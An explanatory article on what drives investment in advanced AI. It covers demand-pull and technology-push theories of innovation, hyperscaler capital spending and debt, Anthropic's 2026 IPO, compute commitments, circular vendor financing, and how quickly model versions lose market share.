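# What Drives the Demand for Advanced AI: Commercial Investment, Profit and Military Interest

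## What does it mean to say that demand drives AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing a program, reading a medical scan or steering a drone. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, called models, which cost a great deal to build before anyone pays to use them. Demand drives AI progress in the sense that companies and investors cover this cost because they expect buyers to pay to have tasks done. That expectation sets how fast AI improves and perhaps also what it gets better at.

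Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether demand drives technological progress in general, largely because "demand" can mean several different things.

### From a buyer's task to a better model

In an invented example, an insurer handles a million claims a year and spends $12 of staff time on a first check of each one. An AI model could do the check instead. Model makers usually bill by the token, a short piece of the text that a model reads or writes. If a claim takes 200,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, each check costs $2, and the insurer pays $2 million a year for work that used to cost $12 million.

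The seller is a frontier lab, meaning a company or division that builds the most capable general AI models. A single contract matters less to the lab than how many more it can expect. If it expects to sign 500 such insurers, it expects $1 billion a year. A common measure is run-rate revenue, the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A lab that takes in $100 million in June has a run rate of $1.2 billion, whether or not those customers stay until December.

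The lab needs money well before then, so it raises it from investors. Some buy shares in the lab or lend to it. Others are hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on long-lived assets, which here are mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash left over from their operations after capex. A hyperscaler with plenty of free cash flow can fund AI itself, while others have to persuade lenders.

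Demand for AI brings in money that pays for researchers and for compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. People in the field often measure compute in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. How much compute a budget buys depends on price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar of hardware buys. Training uses compute to produce a model, and inference uses it to run the finished model for users. Labs often reserve compute years ahead, based on guesses about future demand, through contracts called compute commitments, under which they may owe the money even if the machines stand idle.

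If all this produces a more capable model, the insurer may use it for disputed claims as well as routine ones, and firms that had no use for the old model may start buying. The chain then becomes a loop, because greater capability increases demand. But some of the new users never pay the company that trained the model, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public.

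Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* warns against this kind of tidy picture, arguing that models of innovation as a smooth, linear process get the causes wrong. The chain from demand to AI progress can start in the middle. A researcher may find a better method with no customer in mind, or a government may pay for a system it never intends to sell. How much demand drives progress depends on how often the process starts with buyers.

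### Derived demand

An insurer that wants claims checked creates demand for chips, because chips help to check them. Economists call this derived demand: people want an input because they want what it helps to produce. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary superintelligent machine that needs zinc to make paperclips. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary paperclip factory. If offices stop buying paperclips, the factory stops ordering zinc, even though the zinc itself hasn't changed.

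An insurer that used AI to check a million claims a year, at 200,000 tokens each, would use 200 billion tokens. If one H100 can process 5 billion tokens a year, the insurer would need 40 chips, and 500 such insurers would need 20,000. If a new chip did twice the work, they would need only 10,000, unless cheaper checks brought in enough extra business to keep the rest busy. Demand for AI and demand for chips therefore need not rise at the same rate.

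Those 20,000 chips do inference, so the demand for them comes from claims that insurers are sending in today. A lab trains its next model for customers it does not have yet, so the demand for training chips comes from a forecast. The forecast can be badly wrong for quite a while before anyone can tell from sales, and in the meantime the chips and whatever capability they produce already exist.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

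Demand-pull is the view that expected sales determine how much people invent and what they invent. The opposing view, technology-push, is that new knowledge determines what people invent, and that buyers follow.

The American economist Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand pull. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he granted that every invention builds on earlier ideas, but he thought this did not explain which inventions appear or when. Any body of knowledge would permit far more inventions than ever appear, and some appear long after the necessary knowledge was in place. He looked for the explanation mainly in the costs and benefits that inventors and their backers anticipated.

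Schmookler's best evidence came from American railroads. He compared about a century of railroad patents with railroad investment and railroad share prices, which he used as a stand-in for expected profit. The long swings in all three matched. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally turned one to three years after investment, but the patent office took a year or two to grant them, so Schmookler concluded only that the two had moved together. That made it unlikely that waves of invention had caused the waves of investment. He also listed about 250 important railroad inventions. Across the four industries he studied, he found no obvious case that scientific discoveries had triggered the important inventions, though he allowed that chemistry had made many of those in oil refining and papermaking possible.

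Schmookler saw that inventions also change demand, which complicates the claim that demand drives invention. Railroad investment and railroad patenting both went into long decline after about 1910 because cars and trucks took the traffic, so the invention of the automobile had reduced the demand for railroad inventions.

Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, compared industries with one another. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports his figures and retests his results. Across up to 23 industries, Schmookler counted patents on capital goods (machinery and other equipment) according to the industry that would *use* them. Differences in investment accounted statistically for 85 to 92 percent of the differences in patents, and industries with twice the investment had about twice the patents. When he instead sorted patents by the industry that *made*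 the invention, differences in that industry's own sales accounted for only about 43 percent. Schmookler interpreted this to mean that rich knowledge makes some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, good at inventing, while demand determines which industries their inventions are used in.

Scherer's retest used patents from 443 large corporations and 245 manufacturing categories. The link between investment and patents held, but it was considerably weaker and left room for other influences. Investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods patents, or 38 percent when he used logarithms. In the logarithmic version the slope was 0.69, so an industry with twice the investment had about 60 percent more patents, compared with the 100 percent implied by Schmookler's figures. For inventions in industrial materials, the measures of demand explained at most a fifth of the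 variation.

The sharpest attack on demand-pull targeted a different body of work, studies that asked individual firms where their innovations had come from. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed these studies and objected that most of them defined "demand factors" so broadly that they included influences that belonged elsewhere. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), one of the studies, by Myers and Marquis in 1969, found that market factors had prompted 45 percent of the innovations in its sample, manufacturing needs 30 percent and technical opportunities 21 percent. Myers and Marquis then added the first two together and reported that three-quarters of innovations were responses to demand, even though manufacturing needs, such as making a process run more smoothly, come from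 inside the firm rather than from the market.

Human wants have no obvious limit, so after the fact one can always find a want that an invention met. Schmookler himself once wrote that new goods seldom appear without an existing demand for them, "albeit possibly only latent". If latent demand counts, it is hard to think of a successful product that would be a counterexample, and the theory that demand drives invention cannot be proved wrong.

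Mowery and Rosenberg wanted "demand" to have the economist's narrower meaning. Econlib's *Demand* describes a demand curve as tracing the quantity of a good that buyers demand "at successively different prices". By Mowery and Rosenberg's standard, a researcher who claims demand-pull has to show that the curve facing the firm moved. They thought supply and demand were both crucial, and worried that a one-sided theory would give governments an excuse to neglect basic research.

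Chidamber and Kon suspected that much of the disagreement came from differences in research methods. Studies of single firms and projects tended to find demand pull, while longer and broader studies gave more mixed results. For instance, a 1976 history of high-fructose corn syrup used forty years of records to trace the sweetener back to medical research on cell metabolism, which nobody had undertaken with a sweetener in mind. A study that began with the product launch would have missed that research.

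### What would tell the two apart in AI

Rising sales don't by themselves show that demand is driving AI progress, because technical progress can also raise sales. Suppose buyers would order 1 million tasks a year at $10 each and 8 million at $2 each. If a technical advance lets a lab cut its price from $10 to $2, its revenue rises from $10 million to $16 million. Demand has grown in the everyday sense, but the demand curve has not moved, because buyers would still order the same number of tasks at each price as before.

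When a model learns to do something new, buyers will pay more for it. This shifts the demand curve, so it seems to meet Mowery and Rosenberg's test, even though the cause is technical. For AI, the test must also require that the shift in what buyers will pay comes from outside AI research.

Demand might shift because a government doubles what it will pay for software that finds flaws in other software, or because a court bars insurers from automating claims. If demand-pull is right, labs should then move money and staff, and after some delay the affected ability should improve faster (or, in the insurers' case, slower) than comparable abilities for which demand did not change. If technology-push is right, the shift should make little difference to capability. Progress should instead jump after a new method or a fall in the price of compute, even in abilities that hardly anyone pays for.

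The comparison is difficult for two reasons. First, a single training run improves many abilities at once, so money invested to improve programming may also make a model better at reading contracts. Demand might then set the overall pace of progress but have only a weak influence on its direction. Second, timing is a poor guide. Schmookler could ask whether patents followed investment, but AI labs deliberately spend ahead of revenue, which both theories would predict. A revenue shortfall that made investors pull back would be more informative. If progress then slowed, that would be good evidence that expected sales had been driving it, while progress at the same rate with much less money would be evidence against the demand theory.

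### Incentives in the AI safety literature

People who worry about the dangers of AI took up the same subject because they wanted to know whether anything would stop AI progress.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than humans, and then to AI far more intelligent still. Each step in his version holds only "absent defeaters", meaning without anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motives, since people might not want to build such systems or might act to prevent them. Chalmers thought that if this process didn't happen, motives were the most likely reason.

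Chalmers reasoned that people who have a capacity will use it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, so a strong enough incentive removes the obstacle he took most seriously, a lack of motivation. He reported a discussion at the West Point military academy about whether the US government might try to block the technology because of its risks. The consensus among the cadets and staff was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. One conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Chalmers added that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints.

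He did not think that money for hardware would be enough. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Although his argument was about motives, this point fits the technology-push view, since demand can fund the search for an idea without guaranteeing that anyone finds it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opens *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013; published in a journal in 2014) with the claim that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a blog post partly excerpted from the paper, he gave two reasons. The first was that autonomous systems can act faster. A system that has to wait for a person to approve each new action moves at human pace, which can mean losing in high-frequency trading or missile defence.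 The second was that they are easy to copy. Once somebody has built an agent that runs a small web business at a profit, a second one costs almost nothing, whereas a business that needs people has to hire them again each time. Rivals would have to respond in kind. Given these pressures and the steady improvement of computer hardware, he expected very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade.

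His evidence for the economic half of his argument was weaker than his reasoning. In slides from the following year, Omohundro (2014) listed recent investments under the heading of economic pressure, including Amazon's $775 million purchase of the robot maker Kiva, Google's $500 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind and IBM's $1 billion investment in its Watson system. These show that large companies were making speculative investments, but not that customers' willingness to pay had changed. A proponent of technology-push could use the same list to argue that firms were buying new knowledge as it appeared.

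Omohundro's pressures also favour systems that can be much narrower than those frontier labs build. A trading program, for example, has to be fast and run without human supervision, but it doesn't need general ability. Thompson explains the demand for general ability by noting that spelling out what a system should do in every situation takes a lot of work, much as it would for a car owner to diagnose a strange noise before visiting the mechanic. It is easier to name the goal and leave the method to someone competent. The more tasks people can hand over in this way, Thompson argues, the stronger their incentive to create such systems. His market examples are coding agents, which already take over repetitive programming work and can run for hours at a stretch. Omohundro's date was therefore not far off, though programmers seem to buy these agents more to hand off work than to act milliseconds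 faster than a competitor.

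## Who pays for AI development, and where does the money come from?

Most of the money for AI passes through Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips and build the data centres. For years they paid with what they earned from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four spent more than they took in and had to cover the difference with savings, loans and money from new shareholders.

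The two best-known independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have no older business to fund their work. Customers' payments cover part of their costs, and investors cover the rest. Those investors include venture funds, which buy stakes in private companies; sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state; and the labs' own suppliers. Members of the public have also been able to buy shares in Anthropic since it listed in November 2026.

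These payments overlap, so adding them up would count the same money more than once. Suppose a pension fund buys $100 of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic spends the $100 on renting Google's computers, and Google spends it on chips. An analyst who added the $100 of investment, $100 of cloud revenue and $100 of capital spending would get $300, but Google bought only $100 worth of new chips.

### How much the hyperscalers spend

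Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditure (capex) of roughly $150 billion in 2022, the last full year before OpenAI released GPT-4. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion, and they planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

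Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* covers a longer period and adds Oracle to the four companies. It finds that their combined capital spending has grown 70 percent a year since GPT-4's release, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. If that growth continued, the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. At the time, the companies and outside analysts expected somewhat slower growth, but they seem to have been too cautious. In January the four largest planned to spend about $640 billion, and by October they had added at least $80 billion. Oracle would need to spend only $30–50 billion for the total to reach $770 billion.

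TrendForce's analysts give a much larger figure, $957 billion for 2026, mainly because they count nine companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among them. But the number of companies can't be the only difference, because TrendForce's growth rate of 106 percent for 2026 implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, no more than Epoch AI found for five.

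Leases probably explain part of this. A finance lease is close to buying something on credit, because the company uses the asset for most of its life and pays in instalments. If a company buys $10 billion of servers with cash and takes another $5 billion on a finance lease, its capex is $15 billion if the lease is included and $10 billion if it isn't. Companies differ on this when they announce their results, so Epoch AI used their financial filings to count cash spending and new finance leases for all five. None of these totals covers AI alone. Amazon's capex, for instance, includes spending on warehouses.

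TrendForce forecasts that its nine companies will invest more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, and has raised its growth forecast from 50 to 60 percent. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) summarises research by the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings on six companies. This group leaves out the Chinese companies in TrendForce's group and adds SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI.

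### Spending more than comes in

Capex has grown much faster than the cash that pays for it. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese financial site's digest of brokers' research, reports that cash capex at four big cloud companies rose 108 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before capex) rose 10.4 percent. For example, a company with $100 of operating cash flow and $60 of capex would have $40 left. After a year of growth at those rates, it would bring in about $110, spend about $125 and be about $15 short.

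The table shows the companies' spending plans, as Fitzgerald lists them, and their free cash flow for the quarter. The cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the latest earnings. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2026 capex plan, as of January | 2026 capex plan, as of October | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
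| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |

A single quarter's figures can mislead. Alphabet's shortfall came partly from a $5.2 billion European Union fine and from stocking up on TPUs, the AI chips it designs and now sells. Microsoft had a surplus partly because outside data-centre operators delivered late, which held its spending to about $45 billion when it had planned about $50 billion. Amazon's position is clearer because its figures cover a full year. Its free cash flow was about −$42 billion in the twelve months to September, compared with +$15 billion in the twelve months before.

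Alphabet's capex for the quarter equalled 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and Meta's about 106 percent. Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that analysts at Arete Research expected capex to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow for the year as a whole. S&P is more pessimistic, expecting all six companies in its group to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. It doesn't project a recovery until 2029, and even that depends on its assumption that revenue growth will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028.

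Customers pay for much of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the quarter. But plenty of cloud revenue is unrelated to AI, and some of it comes from AI labs spending their investors' money. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future business at the end of September. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts with it worth about $295 billion, and even after subtracting what they have already used, they probably account for a large part of the total.

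### Bonds and private credit

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of stock, raising more than four times its free cash flow shortfall for the quarter. Alphabet will need the money soon, because its plan for the year requires another $63–73 billion of capital expenditure by the end of December.

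The bank Morgan Stanley projected that the industry would issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the year before. Minevich (2026) cites this forecast as a reason for concern in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*. Borrowing on that scale would make lenders one of the biggest sources of money for AI, though some of the new debt will presumably replace old debt.

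Some of the money comes from private credit, in which investment firms lend directly, without a public bond sale. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, described a plan for one such deal to supply Anthropic with chips. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were lining up lenders for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold particular assets. The vehicle would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

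The vehicle now has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. The lenders are therefore relying mostly on Broadcom's credit, even though Anthropic uses the chips.

### Investors in the labs

Private investors put $239.1 billion into AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to figures cited by Minevich, who sees a steep decline. Two very large deals distort these totals. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. If the figures include each deal in full in its own quarter, all other companies raised about $117 billion, $88 billion and $103 billion, a much smaller decline. Venture funding for AI therefore depends heavily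 on two companies.

Anthropic (2026) then turned to the stock market, announcing on November 20 that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this before fees. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it was the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, even before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. It exceeded the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June.

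In addition, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips, sell computing power or do both. Their shares belong to a non-voting class held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). More than a fifth of the new money Anthropic raised that week came from companies that gain when AI labs buy more hardware.

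EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that the sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion expected earlier. OpenAI was still private in early December and had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

### Long commitments, short contracts

Anthropic rents most of its computers. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it told investors "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending was one of two main reasons the company gave for going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

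A lab can avoid such bills through compute commitments. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) found commitments of at least $475 billion for cloud computing in Anthropic's October prospectus, the document that companies publish before selling shares. Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion.

That first prospectus left the total blank. Anthropic filled it in on November 2, at $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. Both figures cover all its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute, including some signed after September. The payments run until 2045, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

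Anthropic could get out of some of this. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, read the terms in the October filing:

- Anthropic has to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 (a figure it raised to $121.3 billion a week later) and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the machines, and it can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to put things right.
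- It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. After early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

About a quarter of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, or $213.8 billion, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn notes that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, and it now owes suppliers more than 80 times that amount.

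That ratio overstates the problem, because customers without a long contract often stay. A fairer comparison is with what customers currently spend. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due to suppliers over the following twelve months. If sales stopped growing, these commitments would take all of its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries. The company acknowledges the need for growth in its filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

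However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion on hand. The money it raised in November brings the amount on hand to nearly $250 billion, more than half of what falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could survive a bad year or two, but it would need much higher sales or another large round of fundraising to meet the rest of its commitments.

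OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so its commitments are harder to establish. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally of signed compute contracts by the investor site AIStockWire, puts OpenAI at $730.4 billion and Anthropic at $671.5 billion. Both figures include contracts that only set an upper limit on spending. The tally for Anthropic is well below the company's own total, probably because it leaves out some leases. OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. AIStockWire also counts $248 billion in commitments to Amazon from the two labs together. Subtracting Anthropic's share leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

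On this basis OpenAI is more exposed. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, so its contracts equal about 18 years of revenue at that pace, compared with about 10 for Anthropic. The two companies count revenue differently, so the gap is approximate. OpenAI may also find it easier to cancel its contracts, since the cancellation terms of most of them are not public. Many of its customers can leave easily too, because they are individuals who subscribe by the month.

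### How a circular deal works

Several of the companies that collect these payments also finance the labs. Critics call such deals circular. The one between Amazon and Anthropic works like this, on the terms Zinner describes:

1. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to buy about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares.
2. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion on Amazon's computers by April 2036.
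3. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. In return Amazon gets more shares, up to a cap of 12 percent of the company.
4. Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue. Some of that money may have been Amazon's in the first place.
5. If investors take the growing business as a sign of strong demand, both companies' shares may rise, which makes it easier for them to raise money for the next round.

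Broadcom finances Anthropic even more directly, by leasing it equipment and agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can't draw any of this as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

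These deals can be seen as ordinary vendor finance. Carmakers lend to car buyers who really do want cars. The seller often understands the product and the customer better than a bank does, and may accept more risk because it also profits from the sale. Google's deal with Anthropic fits this description fairly well. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can withhold money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so its further support depends partly on other people buying Anthropic's products.

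The less comforting view is that sellers are creating the demand with their own money. Minevich asks how much of the demand for compute is "organic" and how much is financed by the companies that benefit from it. Amazon's terms are more open to this objection than Google's, because Amazon's additional money depends on computing capacity rather than sales. If a lab orders more chips because a supplier offered it better credit, the order is weak evidence of what buyers will pay for AI, even though it looks like any other order in the supplier's accounts.

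The sums favour the first view in Anthropic's case, though not decisively. The most Google, Amazon and Broadcom have agreed to provide under their 2026 deals, plus the $26.0 billion of shares suppliers bought in November, comes to about $118 billion. That is roughly a quarter of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But rent that a supplier accepts in notes doesn't count as cash spent, and the suppliers' money arrives before many of the bills are due. For the next year or two, suppliers could be paying for a larger share of Anthropic's orders than the long-run totals suggest.

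Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, but its largest known deal of this kind leaves the supplier, Nvidia, with more of the risk. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay the rent, Nvidia would have to pay it while also losing one of its biggest customers.

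## Why does it pay a company to build a more capable model?

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop and much less to run. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and charges customers $10 for a job that uses $3 of computing. It keeps $7 per job, so it needs about 143 million jobs to earn back the billion, and after that, the $7 from each job is profit. Software and drug companies make money in much the same way.

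A patent can protect a new drug from copies for years, but nothing stops another lab from releasing a better model next month, or an open-weight model that is good enough for most customers. A lab therefore builds a more capable model partly to win customers and partly to keep the ones it has.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long a model's earning power lasts. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models and can switch between them by changing one line of text. They tracked each model version's share of total customer spending on the marketplace.

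Measured from its fourth week on sale, the median frontier version lost half of its share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96 percent in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the company's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the estimation method. Price competition had almost no effect. Programmers switched fastest, and a version lost half of its share of their work in about nine weeks. The same loss took seven months in role-play, and the share did not fall in translation.

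A model version can lose market share without losing revenue. OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned roughly what it had at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than the big labs' revenue. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy there, and they probably switch more slowly.

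Zhang and colleagues used the same data to estimate how strongly buyers respond to capability. The best available models improve by about one standard deviation a year on the study's capability scale, and a lead of that size multiplies a model version's share by about fifteen if nothing else differs. A leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would lose about 87 percent of its share in a year. If all developers of closed models stopped together, each would still lose about 41 percent of its share a year to improving open-weight models.

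### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in 2025 how a lab could lose more money every year even though each of its models was a success. He gave a deliberately simplified example on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. The lab trains a model in one year and sells it in the next. In billions of dollars:

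| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

The first two models each bring in twice what they cost, but the company's losses still grow about tenfold a year because it pays for a much more expensive model before the previous one has brought in all its revenue. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company.

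Suppose that every dollar a lab spends on training brings in *r* dollars the following year, after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and that the lab spends *g* times as much on its next model. For each dollar it spent on the last model, it ends the year with *r* − *g* dollars. The models make money if *r* is greater than 1, but the lab makes money only if *r* is greater than *g*. In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. If the lab raised its spending by only half each year, *g* would be 1.5 and the lab would make a profit with the same models.

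The argument depends on *r* staying high as models get more expensive, which Amodei thought it would. Ten times the spending might turn a model that works like a smart undergraduate into one that works like a smart PhD student, and he said that pharmaceutical companies often value the second about ten times as highly.

He saw two ways for the growth to end. Models might become so expensive that labs could not build larger ones, which would leave a large and very profitable business. Or models might stop getting better, and the lab would have spent a lot of money, one time, for nothing. In the example, the first two models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the $10 billion model brought in only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, it would lose $8 billion, more than seven times that profit.

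### A shorter life or a thinner margin

Amodei mostly left out the cost of serving customers and assumed that each model would sell for a full year. The next table relaxes both assumptions for a model that costs $1 billion and brings in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year until a rival replaces it, and nothing after that. The margin is the share of revenue left after serving costs. Results are in billions of dollars.

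| Margin | 6 months of sales | 12 months | 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 60% | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 80% | −0.2 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

At a 60 percent margin, a model that would have made a profit of $0.2 billion loses $0.4 billion if a rival arrives six months early. A model that lasts only six months would lose money at any realistic margin, because it would barely break even if serving customers cost nothing. An outsider who sees only the lab's total losses can't tell whether its models are paying for themselves.

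Real models fade gradually, and Zhang and colleagues give a condition for that case. A version repays its cost *C* if

margin × *M* × *R* ≥ *C*

where *R* is its revenue four weeks after launch, scaled up to a year, and *M* is the number of years of such revenue that it earns over its whole life. If the market doesn't grow, *M* is only 0.40. If the market grows about as fast as the leading labs' revenue has, *M* is between 0.53 and 0.65. At a 60 percent margin, a model that cost $1 billion would then have to reach a run rate of $2.6–3.1 billion within about a month of launch, so the $2 billion a year in the table would not be enough.

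That is a demanding target, but a lab can release several versions of one underlying model and carry data, methods and infrastructure over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated capability loses only 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a version. A model that never earns back the cost of its training may still be worth building if it makes the next one better. This also makes it harder to treat each model as a separate company, as Amodei does, because much of what a lab spends on one model benefits its successors.

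### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's actual revenue grew roughly tenfold a year, as in Amodei's example, but from a higher level. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. (Amodei told Collison that the company had achieved its target of $100 million in the first year, so he presumably meant run-rate revenue.)

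Anthropic's 2025 accounts still fitted his pattern. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports from late in the year, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion of its revenue on serving customers. The remaining $1.8 billion was less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for research.

Kahn reported very different figures for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a serving cost of $2.4 billion, which left $13.9 billion, a margin of 85 percent. It spent $9.7 billion of that on research and development. The remaining $4.2 billion didn't quite cover selling, administration and other costs, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

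The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries. It can't be just computing and infrastructure for research, as Kahn describes it, because Anthropic's computing for all purposes cost $8.945 billion in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 85 percent margin also deserves some caution, because it depends on how Anthropic divides its computing bill between customers and research. If Anthropic counted the entire bill as a cost of serving customers, the margin would be 45 percent.

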